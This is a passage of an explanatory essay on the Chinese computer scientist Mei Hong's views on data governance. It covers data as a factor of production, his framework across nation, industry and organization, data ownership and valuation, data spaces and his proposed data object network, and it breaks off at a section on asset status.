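# Mei Hong on data governance and data as a factor of production

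## Who is Mei Hong, and what problem do his writings on data governance address?

Mei Hong (梅宏) is a Chinese computer scientist, professor at Peking University and member of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. He made his career in software engineering. Since the mid-2010s he has also worked on big data, and more recently on data governance (数据治理), meaning the rules, rights and duties that determine who may hold, share and use data, and on what conditions. Chinese policy counts data as a factor of production (生产要素), an input to economic output like land, labour or capital. Mei argues that data will serve the economy in that way only if the nation, each industry and each organization govern it under one coordinated system.

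### Career

Mei received his doctorate in computer software from Shanghai Jiao Tong University in 1992 and moved the same year to Peking University, where he became dean of the School of Electronics Engineering and Computer Science in 2006. The Chinese Academy of Sciences elected him a member in 2011. He was then vice-president of Shanghai Jiao Tong University (2013–2016), the Beijing Institute of Technology (2016–2019) and the Academy of Military Sciences (2019–2023). From 2020 to 2024 he was president of the China Computer Federation, a national society for the computing profession.

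His research, according to the University of Macau's *講者簡介 Speaker Profile*, concerns component-based software and middleware. Component-based development assembles programs from reusable parts, and middleware lets separately built programs work together. This work is relevant to data governance because much of an economy's data sits inside systems that different organizations built for their own purposes, and getting it out is partly a middleware problem. Mei's later proposal for a Data Switching Service Network (DSSN), which would handle data as an object independent of those systems, seems to reflect that training.

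He has also long worked on big data for the state. He led the big data working group of the national committee for information technology standards, and he headed two drafting groups. One drafted the plan for "cloud computing and big data", a programme within the state's key research and development scheme. The other drafted the proposal and plan for the big data project in Science and Technology Innovation 2030, a set of major national projects. He therefore writes about Chinese data policy as an insider, and where his views agree with the policy, readers cannot tell from that alone who influenced whom.

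Mei remains active in the field. Zhao and Wang (2026), in *中国科学院学部“数据科学与应用”科学与技术前沿论坛在苏州举办*, name him as one of four executive chairs of an Academy forum on data science in Suzhou in August 2026, which had data security and governance as one of its three themes.

### The texts, in order

Mei came to governance through a theory about stages of computing. Nanjing Tech University's *“信息化 3.0 与大数据”科学与中国科普报告会* is the abstract of a public lecture he gave on 22 April, in 2015 or 2016. The year is inferred from the speaker's biography, which includes an award he received in 2015 and names as his employer a university he left in 2016. The lecture divides informatization (信息化), the spread of information technology through economy and society, into three phases: standalone computers, networked computers, and a phase marked by the deep mining and combined use of data.

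A second lecture, "Big Data: Technology and Application", dates from his time at the Beijing Institute of Technology, between 2016 and 2019. Its abstract, which the University of Macau printed, describes the digital economy as the new form of economy taking shape in the third phase. Neither lecture's abstract mentions governance. In 2019 he also lectured on the state and prospects of big data (大数据：发展现状与未来趋势) to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature.

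The word "governance" first appears in one of Mei's titles in 2020, with *Theory and Practice of Data Governance*, a Chinese-language book from China Renmin University Press. Peking University's record lists only the English title, but the book is probably 数据治理之论 (roughly, "On Data Governance"). The record also doesn't distinguish between author and editor, so Mei may have edited the book rather than written it. In that case it would mix his views with those of his contributors, and a quotation from it might not represent his own opinion.

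His essay "Big Data and the Digital Economy" (大数据与数字经济) is a firmer source. It appears under his name alone in *大力发展我国数字经济*, a May 2022 collection of teaching materials from Fudan University's School of Marxism. The essay refers to a Politburo study session of October 2021, so he finished it between then and May 2022. It explains why he thinks data matters economically and touches on the strain the digital economy puts on regulators.

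Mei gave his fullest statement on governance itself in a keynote, "Data Spaces from a Data Governance Perspective", on 29 August 2025 at the China International Big Data Industry Expo in Guiyang. A data space (数据空间) is a set of agreed rules and supporting technology that lets organizations share data while keeping control of it. Economic Daily's *Trusted Data Spaces Are the Vehicle and Enabler of Data Governance* (2025) gives highlights of the speech in English. Because this is a translated digest, the general argument is more reliable than the exact wording.

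### Data as a factor of production

Mei begins his case for calling data a factor of production with history. In the 2022 essay, he writes that each major change in the form of the economy has tended to bring new factors with it and to depend on them: labour and land in the agricultural age, capital and technology in the industrial age, and now data. This history is rough, since farmers also needed capital such as ploughs and barns, and it shows at most which inputs became prominent in each period.

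Mei's better argument is that data could help people understand complex systems. If the real world were recorded digitally at a fine enough scale of time and space, the resulting digital image would carry the regularities of what it records. With enough computing power and good methods of analysis, people could then study the image to learn how a complex system behaves when the system itself is hard to study. Mei presents this as a theoretical possibility. He also makes the more practical claim that turning the older factors (labour, land, capital, technology, management, knowledge) into data multiplies what they can produce.

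Western economists have arrived at a similar label through different reasoning. *Personal Data as a Human Right* (2026) reports a distinction that the economists Jones and Tonetti drew in 2020 between ideas and data. An idea is a blueprint for making something, and data is an input that people use to produce, improve or apply the blueprint. For example, a method for forecasting electricity demand is an idea, and the meter readings it uses are data. The International Monetary Fund likewise treats data as an input to goods and services, and also as a driver of innovation.

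But data is a strange input. Take the meter readings again:

- The utility can copy them at almost no cost. Nobody can copy a field.
- It can give them to a city planner and a battery maker and still have them. All three can work with the same readings at the same moment, whereas two farmers cannot both plant the same field.
- The readings may be worth a great deal to the battery maker and nothing to a shoe shop, so they have no obvious single price.

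Wang Hanyang's report *魏凯(中国信通院云计算与大数据研究所副所长)* covers a November 2020 lecture at Peking University by Wei Kai of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute. Wei said that data is an "experience good", meaning that buyers learn its worth only by using it, and that one dataset cannot easily replace another. He concluded that traditional methods work poorly for valuing data, assigning rights over it and recording it in accounts.

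These properties conflict. Because sharing data costs so little and takes nothing from the first holder, wide use seems efficient. But a holder who cannot control copies, or prove the data's value before handing it over, has good reason not to share it. Ordinary property rules do not resolve this conflict by themselves, so governance is also needed. Calling data a factor of production does not settle who ought to have it either. *Personal Data as a Human Right* points out that the term describes the economic role of personal data and leaves its moral and legal status open.

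Chinese policy moved towards the same vocabulary over the second half of the 2010s. The State Council's *Outline of Operations to Stimulate the Development of Big Data* (2015) called data a "fundamental strategic national resource" and complained that government departments shared too little of it, that overall planning was missing and that legislation lagged. Its remedies were mostly administrative. Departments were to have a common structure for sharing data by the end of 2017, and the state was to build a single platform for opening government data to the public by the end of 2018. It also barred most lower-level governments from building new, isolated information systems, and it chose Guizhou, the province where Mei would give his 2025 keynote, for a regional trial. In October 2019 a decision of the Party's Central Committee went further and named data among the factors of production,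 alongside labour, capital, land, knowledge, technology and management, whose contribution the market should assess and reward. The change of word has consequences. A government can order its departments to share a resource, but a factor that earns a return raises the question of who should receive it. (Accounts differ on the starting date: *A Survey on Data Markets* (2024) credits a guideline of April 2020 with the first recognition of data as a factor, the fifth after land, labour, capital and technology. The count has stuck, and Liang and Zhang (2026), in *Data Flow Should Be Safe and Steady*, still use it.)

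### The problem as Mei states it

Mei opened the 2025 keynote by asking how a state should regulate internet companies that behave as monopolists, and whether the industrial era's concept of monopoly fits a digital platform. He also asked how a state should manage public opinion online, protect privacy and keep data secure, and he raised the regulation of blockchain and the social and ethical concerns about big data and AI. According to Economic Daily's digest, he answered that traditional systems of governance can no longer fully meet these needs.

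The digest contains no case of a regulator failing, so the claim needs some explanation. On monopoly, the difficulty is that competition authorities have traditionally focused on prices and market shares, while a platform may charge its users nothing and draw much of its strength from their data. Another essay in the Fudan collection, by the economist Lin Jiang, is more concrete than Mei about Chinese markets. Lin describes platforms that forced a choice between themselves and a rival, blocked each other's services and misused data, and traces this behaviour to economies of scale and scope that let one or a few firms dominate.

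Mei writes about older industries as well as internet giants. His 2022 essay cites estimates that put the digital economies of 47 countries at 32.6 trillion US dollars in 2020, with 84.4% coming from older industries taking up digital technology and the rest from the information technology industry itself. Such totals depend heavily on what is counted as digital, but on these figures factories, hospitals and power companies matter at least as much as the platforms. Mei expects the gains to come from opening, sharing and moving data, first between the departments of one organization, then between firms along a supply chain, then across industries that had no dealings before. As data moves further from whoever collected it, it becomes harder for any one body to set the rules.

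He also predicted in that essay that the following ten years would deeply reshape global governance. Four years later, Tan Tieniu (2026), who chaired the Suzhou forum with Mei, writes in *完善全球数据治理 让数据红利更好造福各国人民* that systems of data governance are still adjusting markedly more slowly than digital technology is advancing. Tan is concerned with the international side. A company that enters several markets must meet several sets of rules and duplicate its arrangements for storing and transferring data. Newer hazards, such as deliberately corrupted data, spread through chains of models, services and suppliers until it is hard to establish who is responsible. Tan's essay appeared in the Party's leading newspaper and argues for a Chinese diplomatic position, so its account of who is to blame (chiefly the United States) calls for caution, but its observation about the lag does not depend on that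 account.

### Digital governance and data governance

Mei thinks part of the problem is that scholars have not agreed on terminology. The 2025 keynote distinguishes two terms that people often confuse.

Digital governance is the wider concept, and it has two sides. One is governing a digital society, for instance deciding what a dominant platform may do to its sellers. The other is using digital technology to govern, as when a city plans its bus routes from travel records. Mei acknowledges that the two overlap considerably. Governments, businesses and citizens all take part, and problems arise at every level from the nation to the neighbourhood.

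Data governance governs data itself. It sets rules for how data circulates and clarifies each party's rights and responsibilities, provided that security and personal privacy are protected. In Mei's account, it covers the recognition of data as an asset, the systems for managing data, data sharing and use, and data protection.

Data governance supports digital governance, which cannot work without data. In the examples above, the competition authority needs the platform's transaction records and the city needs the travel records. Someone must first settle whether they may have these records, in what form, and what they owe the people the records describe. Otherwise, a state could fail to enforce even an excellent law on platforms.

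The keynote lists privacy and security both among the challenges of digital transformation at large and as part of data governance, so the two topics overlap. Still, distinguishing them gives Mei a narrower subject than "the digital", one for which it is possible to write definite rules.

Mei also defines data governance much more broadly than most managers do. Olavsrud (2020), in *資料治理*, a guide for business readers, defines it as the system that determines who within an organization has authority over its data assets and how they may use them. The guide quotes similar definitions from two professional bodies. The Data Governance Institute describes a system of decision rights and responsibilities for information processes, following an agreed model. DAMA, the data management association, describes planning, oversight and control over data and its use, as one part of data management. A company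 can do all of this well without sharing any data outside the company. Mei's definition centers on the circulation of data between parties. No single company can write the rules for that, so he includes the industry and the nation as well.

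## How does his framework divide the work between nation, industry and organization?

Mei's definition of data governance covers its object (data itself), means (rules for circulating data), precondition (security and privacy) and aim. The aim, as worded in Economic Daily's digest of the 2025 keynote, is "constructive multi-stakeholder interaction", in which the parties cooperate, take part and share the benefits.

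He wants all three levels to work on the same four tasks: asset status, management institutions, sharing and opening, and security and privacy. Sharing data means giving it to particular parties, while opening it means releasing it to the public. The English digest combines two of the four tasks at one point but separates them in its last paragraph.

### The grid

The four tasks and three levels make twelve cells, which Mei does not discuss one by one. The table collects his remarks from the keynote and from a speech of 30 April 2025, which Huanqiu (2025) reported in *梅宏院士:数据要素化三大问题值得关注*. The level for each remark is inferred from who would have to act on it.

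| | Asset status | Management institutions | Sharing and opening | Security and privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Nation** | Make data an asset in law | One unified national system, with no institutions named | Open more public data, perhaps after sorting it into classes and grades | Balance security against development, by means still unknown |
| **Industry** | (empty) | Standards and specifications for data spaces | Data spaces that connect many holders and users | Controls on how the parties in a data space use data |
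| **Organization** | Enter data in the accounts | Rebuild structure and operations around data | (empty) | (empty) |

The national row has the most in it, which is unsurprising given that Mei has drafted plans for the state. The organization's row has little in it. A hospital manager would learn from it that data belongs in the accounts and at the center of operations, but not when to release a file.

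The columns are not fixed either. In an August 2024 keynote reported by 贵阳日报 (2024), Mei listed five obstacles to making data a factor of production: asset status, the assignment of rights, circulation and trading, the distribution of returns, and security and privacy. The list, which he repeated in April 2025, leaves out management institutions. The four tasks don't include dividing the returns, although the definition includes shared benefits. The tasks are safer to read as headings for a discussion than as a finished classification.

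In Mei's framework, law gives data its status as an asset, and standards support its management. Mei, a software engineer, calls technology "merely a supporting tool". He complains that in many places people treat building data spaces as a purely technical job, when no technology can settle who owns the data.

### Security and privacy

At the end of the keynote, Mei lists security and privacy alongside sharing as goals of governance. Treating them as preconditions would mean that nobody should circulate data until both are in place. In April 2025 he spoke of balancing security against development. He had asked how to do so at the Guiyang expo two years earlier, as one of ten questions about data as a factor of production, and he said that all ten still lacked answers.

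A hospital that treats security as a precondition should not share its records whenever it sees a real risk of a leak, while one that treats security as one goal among several may accept a small risk for a large medical benefit.

Mei's complaints suggest that he wants the balance. He said in April 2025 that sharing and opening seemed to be going backwards, with holders less willing to share and very little progress in opening public data. He links this to China's laws on data security and personal information, and to the growing emphasis on how important data is. The second cause is awkward for a policy he supports, because telling every ministry and hospital that its data is valuable gives each of them a reason to keep it. He gave no figures, so the decline is an insider's impression, and he did not separate the effect of the laws from that of the growing emphasis on data.

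Wang Yukai (2023), a professor at the Central Party School, describes a similar reluctance in *数据治理的内涵、困境及其实践路径* and explains it more precisely. He argues that telling officials to open whatever contains no state secrets, trade secrets or private information isn't enough. The grey area around those categories is wide, so officials will find the instruction hard to carry out without clear limits and procedures. At the national level, the CCP Central Committee and State Council's *Constructing a Basic System for Data* (the Data Twenty Articles of December 2022) also encourages sharing while restricting the sharing of classified and personally identifiable information.

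Local governments have been setting up data companies to run public data under licence. Mei worried that this had come to look like the only route, although he thought the companies lacked technical skill and had a structure that discouraged innovation. He tentatively suggested sorting public data further into classes and grades. He did not explain how this would help, but presumably the state could release harmless data to everyone and keep the licensed route for the rest. One example of harmless data, from Wang, is the real-time flight data that China's civil aviation authority opened. A travel app now uses it to tell passengers about delays and gate changes.

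### An illustration: the hospital record

Medical records are harder. Suppose that a university researcher who studies diabetes asks a hospital for the record of a patient it has treated for ten years, along with several thousand records like it. (The case is an illustration and does not come from Mei.)

The nation has to decide what interest the patient and the hospital each have in the record. Hospital test results came up as an example of unclear ownership at a roundtable reported in *数字化转型提速 让数据充分释放"数字力"* (Zhang Yi, in the newspaper Wenhui Bao, 2021). The nation must also decide whether research is a permitted use, when the patient has to consent, how sensitive such records are and which agency supervises. If it decides none of this, the hospital's lawyers cannot tell whether handing over the records is legal, so it is safer for them to refuse. Another hospital may assume it can share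 its records because no rule forbids it.

The health industry has to make records from different hospitals compatible. This requires common codes for diagnoses, a common standard for removing identities, a model agreement for researchers and an agreed way of valuing the work of preparing the data. Dong, He and Cao attempt a scheme for the industry level in *数字健康产业数据治理体系研究*, submitted in late 2023. They specify who governs, which Mei's grid leaves out, as well as what they govern, through which activities, with which tools and to what end.

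Without common standards, the researcher gets files that do not match, and patients' privacy is at risk. If one hospital removes birth dates and another removes postcodes, someone who obtains both sets may be able to match the patients who appear in each and restore the missing details.

The hospital itself has to know what records it holds, name someone who can approve the request, cut the files down to the fields the study needs, and log who receives them. It also has to decide whether to charge and how to enter the data in its accounts. A national plan of January 2025, *关于完善数据流通安全治理 更好促进数据要素市场化价值化的实施方案*, leaves some of this work to the organizations that hold data. They identify and report their important data under state rules, and regions and departments notify them of which data they have confirmed as important. If the hospital does nothing, a lawful request may go unanswered, or a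 doctor may email the researcher a spreadsheet without these checks.

This example is the best support for Mei's claim that the levels need coordinating. The digest states his purpose, a unified national system, but includes little argument for it. A hospital needs the legislature to make its disclosures legal, but the legislature cannot pick the fields that one diabetes study needs. The industry's part is the easiest to do without, since two hospitals and a persistent researcher can agree on codes among themselves, though two hundred hospitals would need a standard.

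### Two other ways of dividing the work

ISO/IEC 38505, an international standard for data governance inside an organization, already covers much of what is missing from the organization level of Mei's framework. In *数据治理国际标准研究*, Li, Hao and He (2017) of the China Electronics Standardization Institute describe the standard's two parts, working from the drafts. The Chinese delegation raised the idea at a committee meeting in Australia in 2014 and formally proposed the standard in Brazil the next year.

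The standard addresses an organization's governing body, such as a hospital's board. The board evaluates how the organization uses data, directs that use and monitors the results. It leaves matters such as storage structure and recovery to managers. Part one contains its own grid, with six rows for what an organization does with data: collect, store, report on, decide with, distribute and dispose of it. The three columns are value, risk and constraint. The researcher's request belongs in the "distribute" row. Under value, the board would ask what the study is worth; under risk, what could leak; and under constraint, what the law and social expectations allow.

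In this scheme, the nation is only a constraint, because the board works within existing law. Mei also asks who should write the law and what it should contain.

Part two of the standard links the board to its managers. The board sets a strategy, which it and the managers turn into policies, such as a rule against collecting information from children under 16. Managers then carry out the policies through controls and processes. The board and managers advise each other, but the board is responsible for directing the work, so a disagreement between two departments can be taken to the board.

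Scaling this to a whole economy would be difficult. *A Governance Model for IoT Data in Global Manufacturing* (2026) contrasts governance within a manufacturer with governance between companies. Inside the firm, thousands of machines may produce millions of readings a second, and software has to apply the rules automatically. Data spaces between firms depend more on contracts and trust. Some techniques carry over, such as checking the rules of use at the point where data leaves, which the model borrows from data spaces.

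Wang's scheme looks closer to Mei's, because it also has three levels:

- The macro level covers principles, strategy, incentives, organizational structure and the division of duties.
- The meso level covers rules, rights, individual responsibilities and information systems.
- The micro level covers procedures, specifications and tools for particular problems.

Wang's levels are degrees of generality and, unlike Mei's nation, industry and organization, are not tied to particular actors. A single hospital could have all three: a strategy for its data, a rule about who approves requests, and a form for the researcher to fill in. A ministry could also have all three. Mei's levels help someone find out who is responsible, while Wang's help them check whether a principle has reached the people who must apply it.

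### When the levels disagree

Dividing the work between nation, industry and organization does not settle which prevails when two of them disagree. Some conflicts are easy to resolve. For example, a hospital's policy cannot override a statute. It is harder if a medical association demands fresh consent for every study while national policy promotes more sharing, or if a city's data company claims an exclusive licence over records that the hospital wants to give directly to the researcher.

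Conflicts also arise within a single row of Mei's grid. Wang describes barriers between government departments and between higher and lower levels of government. He notes that the health code Chinese cities used during the pandemic needed data from the police and from the health, industry, labour and transport authorities. Mei puts all of these bodies in one row and has no separate row for provinces and cities, although the data companies he criticizes were created locally.

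He comes closest to an answer in his August 2024 keynote, where he called for good design at the top and enough room for exploration and innovation. This implies that the center sets the overall design and others experiment within it. He did not say how much room is enough or who would judge whether an experiment has gone too far. He is unhappy with how little sharing there has been under the security laws, so although the precondition in his definition could be read as a rule that security takes priority over sharing, he is unlikely to want that rule applied without limit.

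Wang proposes reorganizing. The city of Yinchuan, for instance, moved its approvals into one bureau and replaced 58 official seals with one. This can work when the offices in dispute belong to the same government, but a hospital cannot be merged with its regulator or its patients.

Almost a year after Mei called coordination crucial, other experts thought the national agencies still needed a coordinator. In July 2026 Legal Daily published *强化数据安全治理法治保障*, a set of recommendations drawing on Chen Bing of Nankai University, Yang Changyu of Yangzhou University and others. It proposes a national body or similar mechanism to coordinate the internet regulator, the central bank and the ministries of public security, justice and industry, among others. It would also give leading firms and industry associations a larger part in drafting national standards, which would directly connect two of Mei's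 levels. The proposal concerns the security of the digital economy, which is only part of what Mei means by governance.

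## How does he think data can be owned and exchanged?

Suppose a smartwatch records a heart rate of 140. The wearer supplied the heartbeat, the watchmaker built the sensor and software that measured it, and a fitness platform stored the reading and matched it to a running route. The owner of an ordinary object can use it, sell it and keep others from using it. If the platform had all these powers over the record, the wearer would lose control of their medical information. If the wearer had them, the watchmaker might need permission to check a faulty sensor. If all three shared them, each could block the other two.

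Zhang Jihong (2023), who worked on Shanghai's 2021 data regulation, gave a simpler example in a panel discussion printed in Wenhui Bao. A diner photographs a dish, writes a review and uploads both to the platform Dianping. Scholars debated whether the review belonged to the diner or to Dianping, and whether copyright law, unfair competition law or the Civil Code should protect it.

Some legal scholars would divide the rights to data. Wang Liming (2023), in *数据何以确权*, places two layers of rights on the same data. The people it comes from keep their prior interests, and those who process it get property rights to hold it, use it, profit from it and dispose of it. Shi Jianzhong (2025), in *数据分层确权的法理构造*, also separates the people whom data is about from those who control or process it. Ran Gaoran (2026), in *财产制度的演化与博弈*, abandons the idea of a single owner because several parties create the value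 together, and would adjust rights of use as the data changes in form, scale and scarcity.

Zhou Hanhua (2023) argues in *数据确权的误区* that assigning property rights in data is a mistake. A property rule forbids taking a thing without the holder's consent, while a liability rule lets people use it but requires them to pay compensation. Zhou argues that only liability rules suit data and that Chinese law already protects data more strongly than liability rules would. Property rights in data would have to be a bundle of separate rights, and if many parties each held a piece, they could block one another until nobody used the data. For the watch record, Wang Liming would ask what right each party has, while Zhou would ask whom a particular use has harmed.

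Mei has not taken a side. How to understand the ownership of data and how to assign rights over it are both among his ten unanswered questions. (The Data Twenty Articles, as Zhang Jihong described them, set the ownership dispute aside to concentrate on the data's economic value.)

### Resource, asset, capital

Mei has said more about asset status. In the April 2025 speech, which China Electronics News (2025) also printed, he divided the process of making data a factor of production into three successive stages:

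- Data becomes a **resource** when someone acquires raw data, then processes and organizes it. A power company does this when it matches meter readings to customers and removes duplicates.
- It becomes an **asset** when the law recognizes it as one, so that a firm can enter it in its accounts like a building. Mei considers this the fundamental guarantee of its value.
- It becomes **capital** when people can measure and exchange its value, so that a firm can manage it as a product. At this stage, he says, data releases its value and creates more.

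Technical work therefore produces the resource, and law turns it into an asset. Turning the asset into capital requires a way to price it and a place to trade it.

Zhu Xiumei and colleagues (2023) use much the same scheme in *数据价值化*, a review of 367 articles, but add a fourth stage between asset and capital, at which data becomes a commodity. This separates selling data from borrowing against it, which Mei combines. A power company that sells a report on electricity use has a product, but if it pledges its data for a loan, it is using the data as capital in the ordinary financial sense.

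The stages need not happen in Mei's order. Du Le, who was on a panel with Zhang Jihong, came from a data exchange founded in 2015, years before the Party's Central Committee named data as a factor of production. Zhang said such exchanges had difficulty assigning rights, setting prices, getting parties into the market, building trust between them and supervising the trade. Evidently, people could try to trade data that lacked secure asset status, but with difficulty. This fits Mei's claim that the law guarantees the value of data, provided that "guarantees" doesn't mean "creates".

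Data can also count as an asset before its ownership is settled. Chinese accounting rules, like international ones, let a firm record a resource that it controls but does not own. A power company might therefore be able to enter its readings in its accounts while the factory's rights in them were still in dispute. This is consistent with Mei's list of obstacles, which separates asset status from the assignment of rights.

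Pricing is the larger problem for the capital stage. Tongji-SEM's *Innovative Business Models Needed to Tap Data’s Asset Value* (2025), an interview with the management scholar Wang Hongwei, lists three methods of valuation. Each has a weakness when applied to meter readings:

- The present value of future earnings depends on uses that nobody may have tried yet.
- Replacement cost shows what it would take to collect the readings again, which may have little to do with how useful they are.
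- Comparison with the market requires sales of similar data, and there may be none.

Two more of Mei's ten questions are whether data has a basic unit of measurement and how to assess its value. Electricity is measured in kilowatt-hours, but gigabytes measure only how much data there is, not how useful it is. TMTPost (2026) reports in *国家数据局：开展新一批可信数据空间创新发展试点* that a round of state pilot data spaces launched in November 2026 will explore charging by the tokens (small units of text or other data) that AI models process, or by the results achieved.

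Mei doesn't expect every dataset to go through all three stages. He said in April 2025 that not all data can become a factor of production.

### Data spaces as sets of rules

In the August 2025 keynote, Mei discussed data spaces as a means of exchanging data. He traced them to the idea of "industrial data spaces", which appeared in 2014 and 2015 during Industry 4.0, the movement to connect factories digitally. The idea then spread beyond manufacturing and developed into an international framework. The International Data Spaces Association (IDSA) publishes the framework's reference model.

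Gao Fuping (2026), in *数据空间制度论*, starts the history earlier, with a 2005 computing concept for searching and combining data that stays in separate databases of different kinds. Germany's Fraunhofer research organization later adapted it for industry. The two accounts are compatible because Gao starts with the technical idea and Mei with the first attempts to get companies to share data that way.

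Gao also explains why companies needed more than the technical idea. The maker of the final product gains most from sharing data along a supply chain, because it can forecast demand better and keep less stock. Suppliers therefore tend to share only what a particular deal requires. If they share more, they worry about who will use the data, whether it will reveal trade secrets, whether they will be liable for others' misuse and whether they will get a fair part of the gains. In a data space, each holder keeps its own data, a shared catalogue lists what exists, and the system combines data only when someone needs it.

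Mei argues that this is mainly a governance framework, and he cites the IDSA's reference architecture model, rules handbook and set of protocols. He says only the protocols contain technical content. That seems too strong, since he also says that version 4.0 of the model, from 2022, defines a system layer and an information layer. His better evidence is the model's purpose, which Economic Daily translates as "secure, controllable, and ownership-preserving data sharing". A system can preserve ownership only if the parties already know who owns what. If the watchmaker and the wearer disagree about who owns the heart-rate record, a data space can only enforce an answer they have already agreed on.

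Gao reaches a similar conclusion from a legal perspective. He calls the data space a methodology rather than a new technology, and warns that builders who neglect its institutions may end up with technology that nobody operates.

### The Data Switching Service Network

Mei nevertheless wants to begin with a network. His proposal for the DSSN has four steps, shown here with the power company's readings:

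1. Separate the data from the business system that produced it. The readings may sit inside billing software that outsiders cannot search.
2. Treat the data as an independent object.
3. Exchange such objects over a network built on the existing internet.
4. Organize them for a particular field and use, following the structure of the physical things they describe. A reading belongs to a meter, the meter to a production line and the line to a factory.

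At the end of the fourth step, the data, the activities that involve it and the relationships between them form a digital twin, a working digital model of something real. Mei calls this a data space. He thinks data must be independent of business systems to be recognized as a factor of production.

The keynote doesn't specify the format of a data object, but a Chinese project called the Internet of Data (数联网) suggests what one might look like. According to *Information Systems Dynamics* (2021), its core is the Digital Object Architecture of Robert Kahn, who also co-designed the internet's basic protocols. *Pathways* defines a digital object as data plus key metadata (data that describes other data), which must include an identifier that other systems use to request the object. This identifier can stay the same when the data moves, unlike an ordinary web address, which usually points to a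 place on a particular server. Common protocols let different systems find objects and work with them.

Mei's university helped develop this technology. Peking University's *Prof. Huang Gang’s team makes significant progress on Internet of Data* (2021) reports that a project led by its School of Computer Science passed a government evaluation that November. The DSSN probably draws on such work, though Mei does not say so in the published highlights of the keynote.

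Other Chinese researchers have proposed similar networks. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Architecture of a new infrastructure for data service in DT era*, use the same abbreviation for a "data sharing service network" that would connect data and support its exchange and sale. Dou Yue and colleagues (2022) propose a national root service for the Internet of Data, with hierarchical identifiers. *Guidelines for National Data Infrastructure Construction*, a plan by three ministries that CSET has translated, includes some of the same components, such as common identifiers, user authentication and a standard interface.

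### An illustration: the factory's electricity records

Suppose that a maker of car parts applies for a loan, and the bank asks for two years of its electricity records, because a fall in use may mean a fall in orders. The local power company holds the readings. (The case is an illustration and does not come from Mei, although a power company did sponsor the event at which he gave the keynote.)

| Step | What the network can handle | What needs a contract or law |
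|---|---|---|
| Find the records | Look up their identifier in a catalogue | Decide whether the catalogue may list them |
| Check who is asking | Authenticate the bank and the factory | Establish who may sign for the factory |
| Get permission | Record consent and attach it to the request | Decide whether the factory, the power company or both must agree |
| Limit the use | End access after 30 days and log each request | Ban resale and set a penalty |
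| Deliver | Send the readings, or run the bank's calculation at the power company and send only the result | Decide who guarantees that the readings are accurate |
| Pay | Count the uses | Set the price and divide the money |
| Correct a mistake | Show which readings the bank received | Decide who compensates the factory if a faulty meter cost it the loan |

The network can handle much of the routine work, but it cannot settle whose permission is needed. The trial guidelines for registering data property rights, *数据产权登记工作指引（试行）* (2026), distinguish the right to hold lawfully obtained data, the right to use it by processing and analysing it, and the right to operate it by providing it to others, such as by transfer or licence. The power company may well have the right to hold the data but not the right to operate it. A clause in its supply contract with the factory could settle this, and a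 registration body could then check the source of the data and issue a certificate. If the factory is a workshop in someone's home, the readings may also show when the family is in, and the law on personal information may apply.

The right to operate also includes using data as security for a debt. The factory might offer its production data as collateral, and the bank would then need some idea of what the data would sell for. The bank doesn't need to price the electricity records in the example, because it uses them only as evidence. A loan secured on data would therefore depend on Mei's capital stage, unlike the loan in the example.

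Lenders already use data in a simpler case. Wang Hongwei describes China Enterprise Cloud Chain, a finance platform that stores trade records on a blockchain and connects to banks' credit systems. Suppliers use electronic contracts and logistics data to verify within seconds what customers owe them, and the platform has provided smaller firms with hundreds of billions of yuan. Ownership is less of a problem there because the contract behind each invoice already names the creditor, whereas nothing comparable establishes who may disclose a factory's electricity readings.

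In April 2025, Mei complained that people tie the use of data too closely to large AI models. He considers data the most important ingredient of such models, but regards training them as only one new use among many and thinks older methods of analysis still have a place. The example also fits this view, because a bank could compare two years of electricity bills in a spreadsheet.

### Can data keep its meaning outside the system that produced it?

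Data may lose what made it useful when it is separated from the system and the people around it. If the factory's electricity use falls almost to zero for two weeks in February, someone at the power company will probably recognize the Spring Festival holiday. If it falls by a third in June, an engineer may know that the factory has installed solar panels. A bank that sees only the numbers could mistake either drop for a sign that the business is in trouble.

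Mei's best reply is the fourth step of his proposal, in which he would reorganize the objects on the network according to the real things they describe. The readings would then come with their links to the meter, the production line and perhaps the solar panels. Because he organizes data by use as well as by field, the same readings could appear in one data space for lenders and another for grid engineers, with different information around them. Digital objects suit this purpose. *FAIR Digital Objects for the Realization of Globally Aligned Data Spaces* (2024) describes them as data structures with associated components that users can query through an identifier, and one component could be a note about the solar panels.

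This works only for context that somebody has written down. The engineer who knows about the panels has no obvious reason to record that knowledge for a bank. In Mei's scheme, that work belongs to the resource stage, which includes processing and organizing data, but he doesn't say who should pay for it.

It may also help to keep the data with the people who understand it. Zhou Yuanchun (2026), who directs the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Computer Network Information Center, proposes packaging scientific data as a service that other researchers can use without copying the original, while the team that produced the data keeps updating and checking it. Mei's separation could work this way too, if "independent" means that outsiders can find and request the readings without going through the billing software. The readings could then stay on the power company's servers.

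### Why begin with a network if technology cannot settle ownership?

Mei criticizes people who treat data spaces as a technical job, and then says that "we should begin by building a network of data objects". This looks inconsistent. The best defence is that the DSSN would make a body of data identifiable, and the law could then attach rights to it. Similarly, a surveyor can mark out a plot of land without deciding who owns it, and a land registry has to identify the plot before it can name the owner. Mei does not use this comparison, but it fits his description of independent data objects as a foundation for recognizing data as a factor of production.

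Identifiers can also make people more willing to share. Zhou Yuanchun says that many scientists withhold data because, after enough copying, nobody can trace where it came from. His team's platform, ScienceDB, gives each dataset a unique identifier and tracks downloads and citations. It now has more than 15 million datasets from over 100 countries and regions, though part of that must be because journals require supporting data. It is also fairly easy to credit a dataset to the team that produced it, but an identifier on the heart-rate record would not show whether the wearer, the watchmaker or the platform should count as its producer.

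The defence is weaker on timing. Mei reports that holders have become less willing to share, and a power company that fears liability will not connect its readings just because a network exists. Registration could also favour whoever registers first. If the power company registers the factory's readings because it runs the servers, others may treat it as the owner before any court or legislature has considered the question. Mei describes trusted data spaces as "built on consensus", but he places them after the network in his order of work. At least the rules on who may register data, and what registration proves, would have to come earlier. Until they exist, the network could begin with data whose ownership nobody disputes, such as a power company's readings from its own substations.

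## How closely has Chinese data policy since 2020 matched his framework?

Chinese policy has taken up all four of Mei's tasks since 2020, often in language close to his. The main difference is that Mei puts legal recognition of data as an asset before its use as capital, whereas Chinese firms have been trading data and borrowing against it while its ownership remains undefined. Several official texts predate the texts of his that resemble them, so the resemblance is weak evidence of his influence.

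### Asset status

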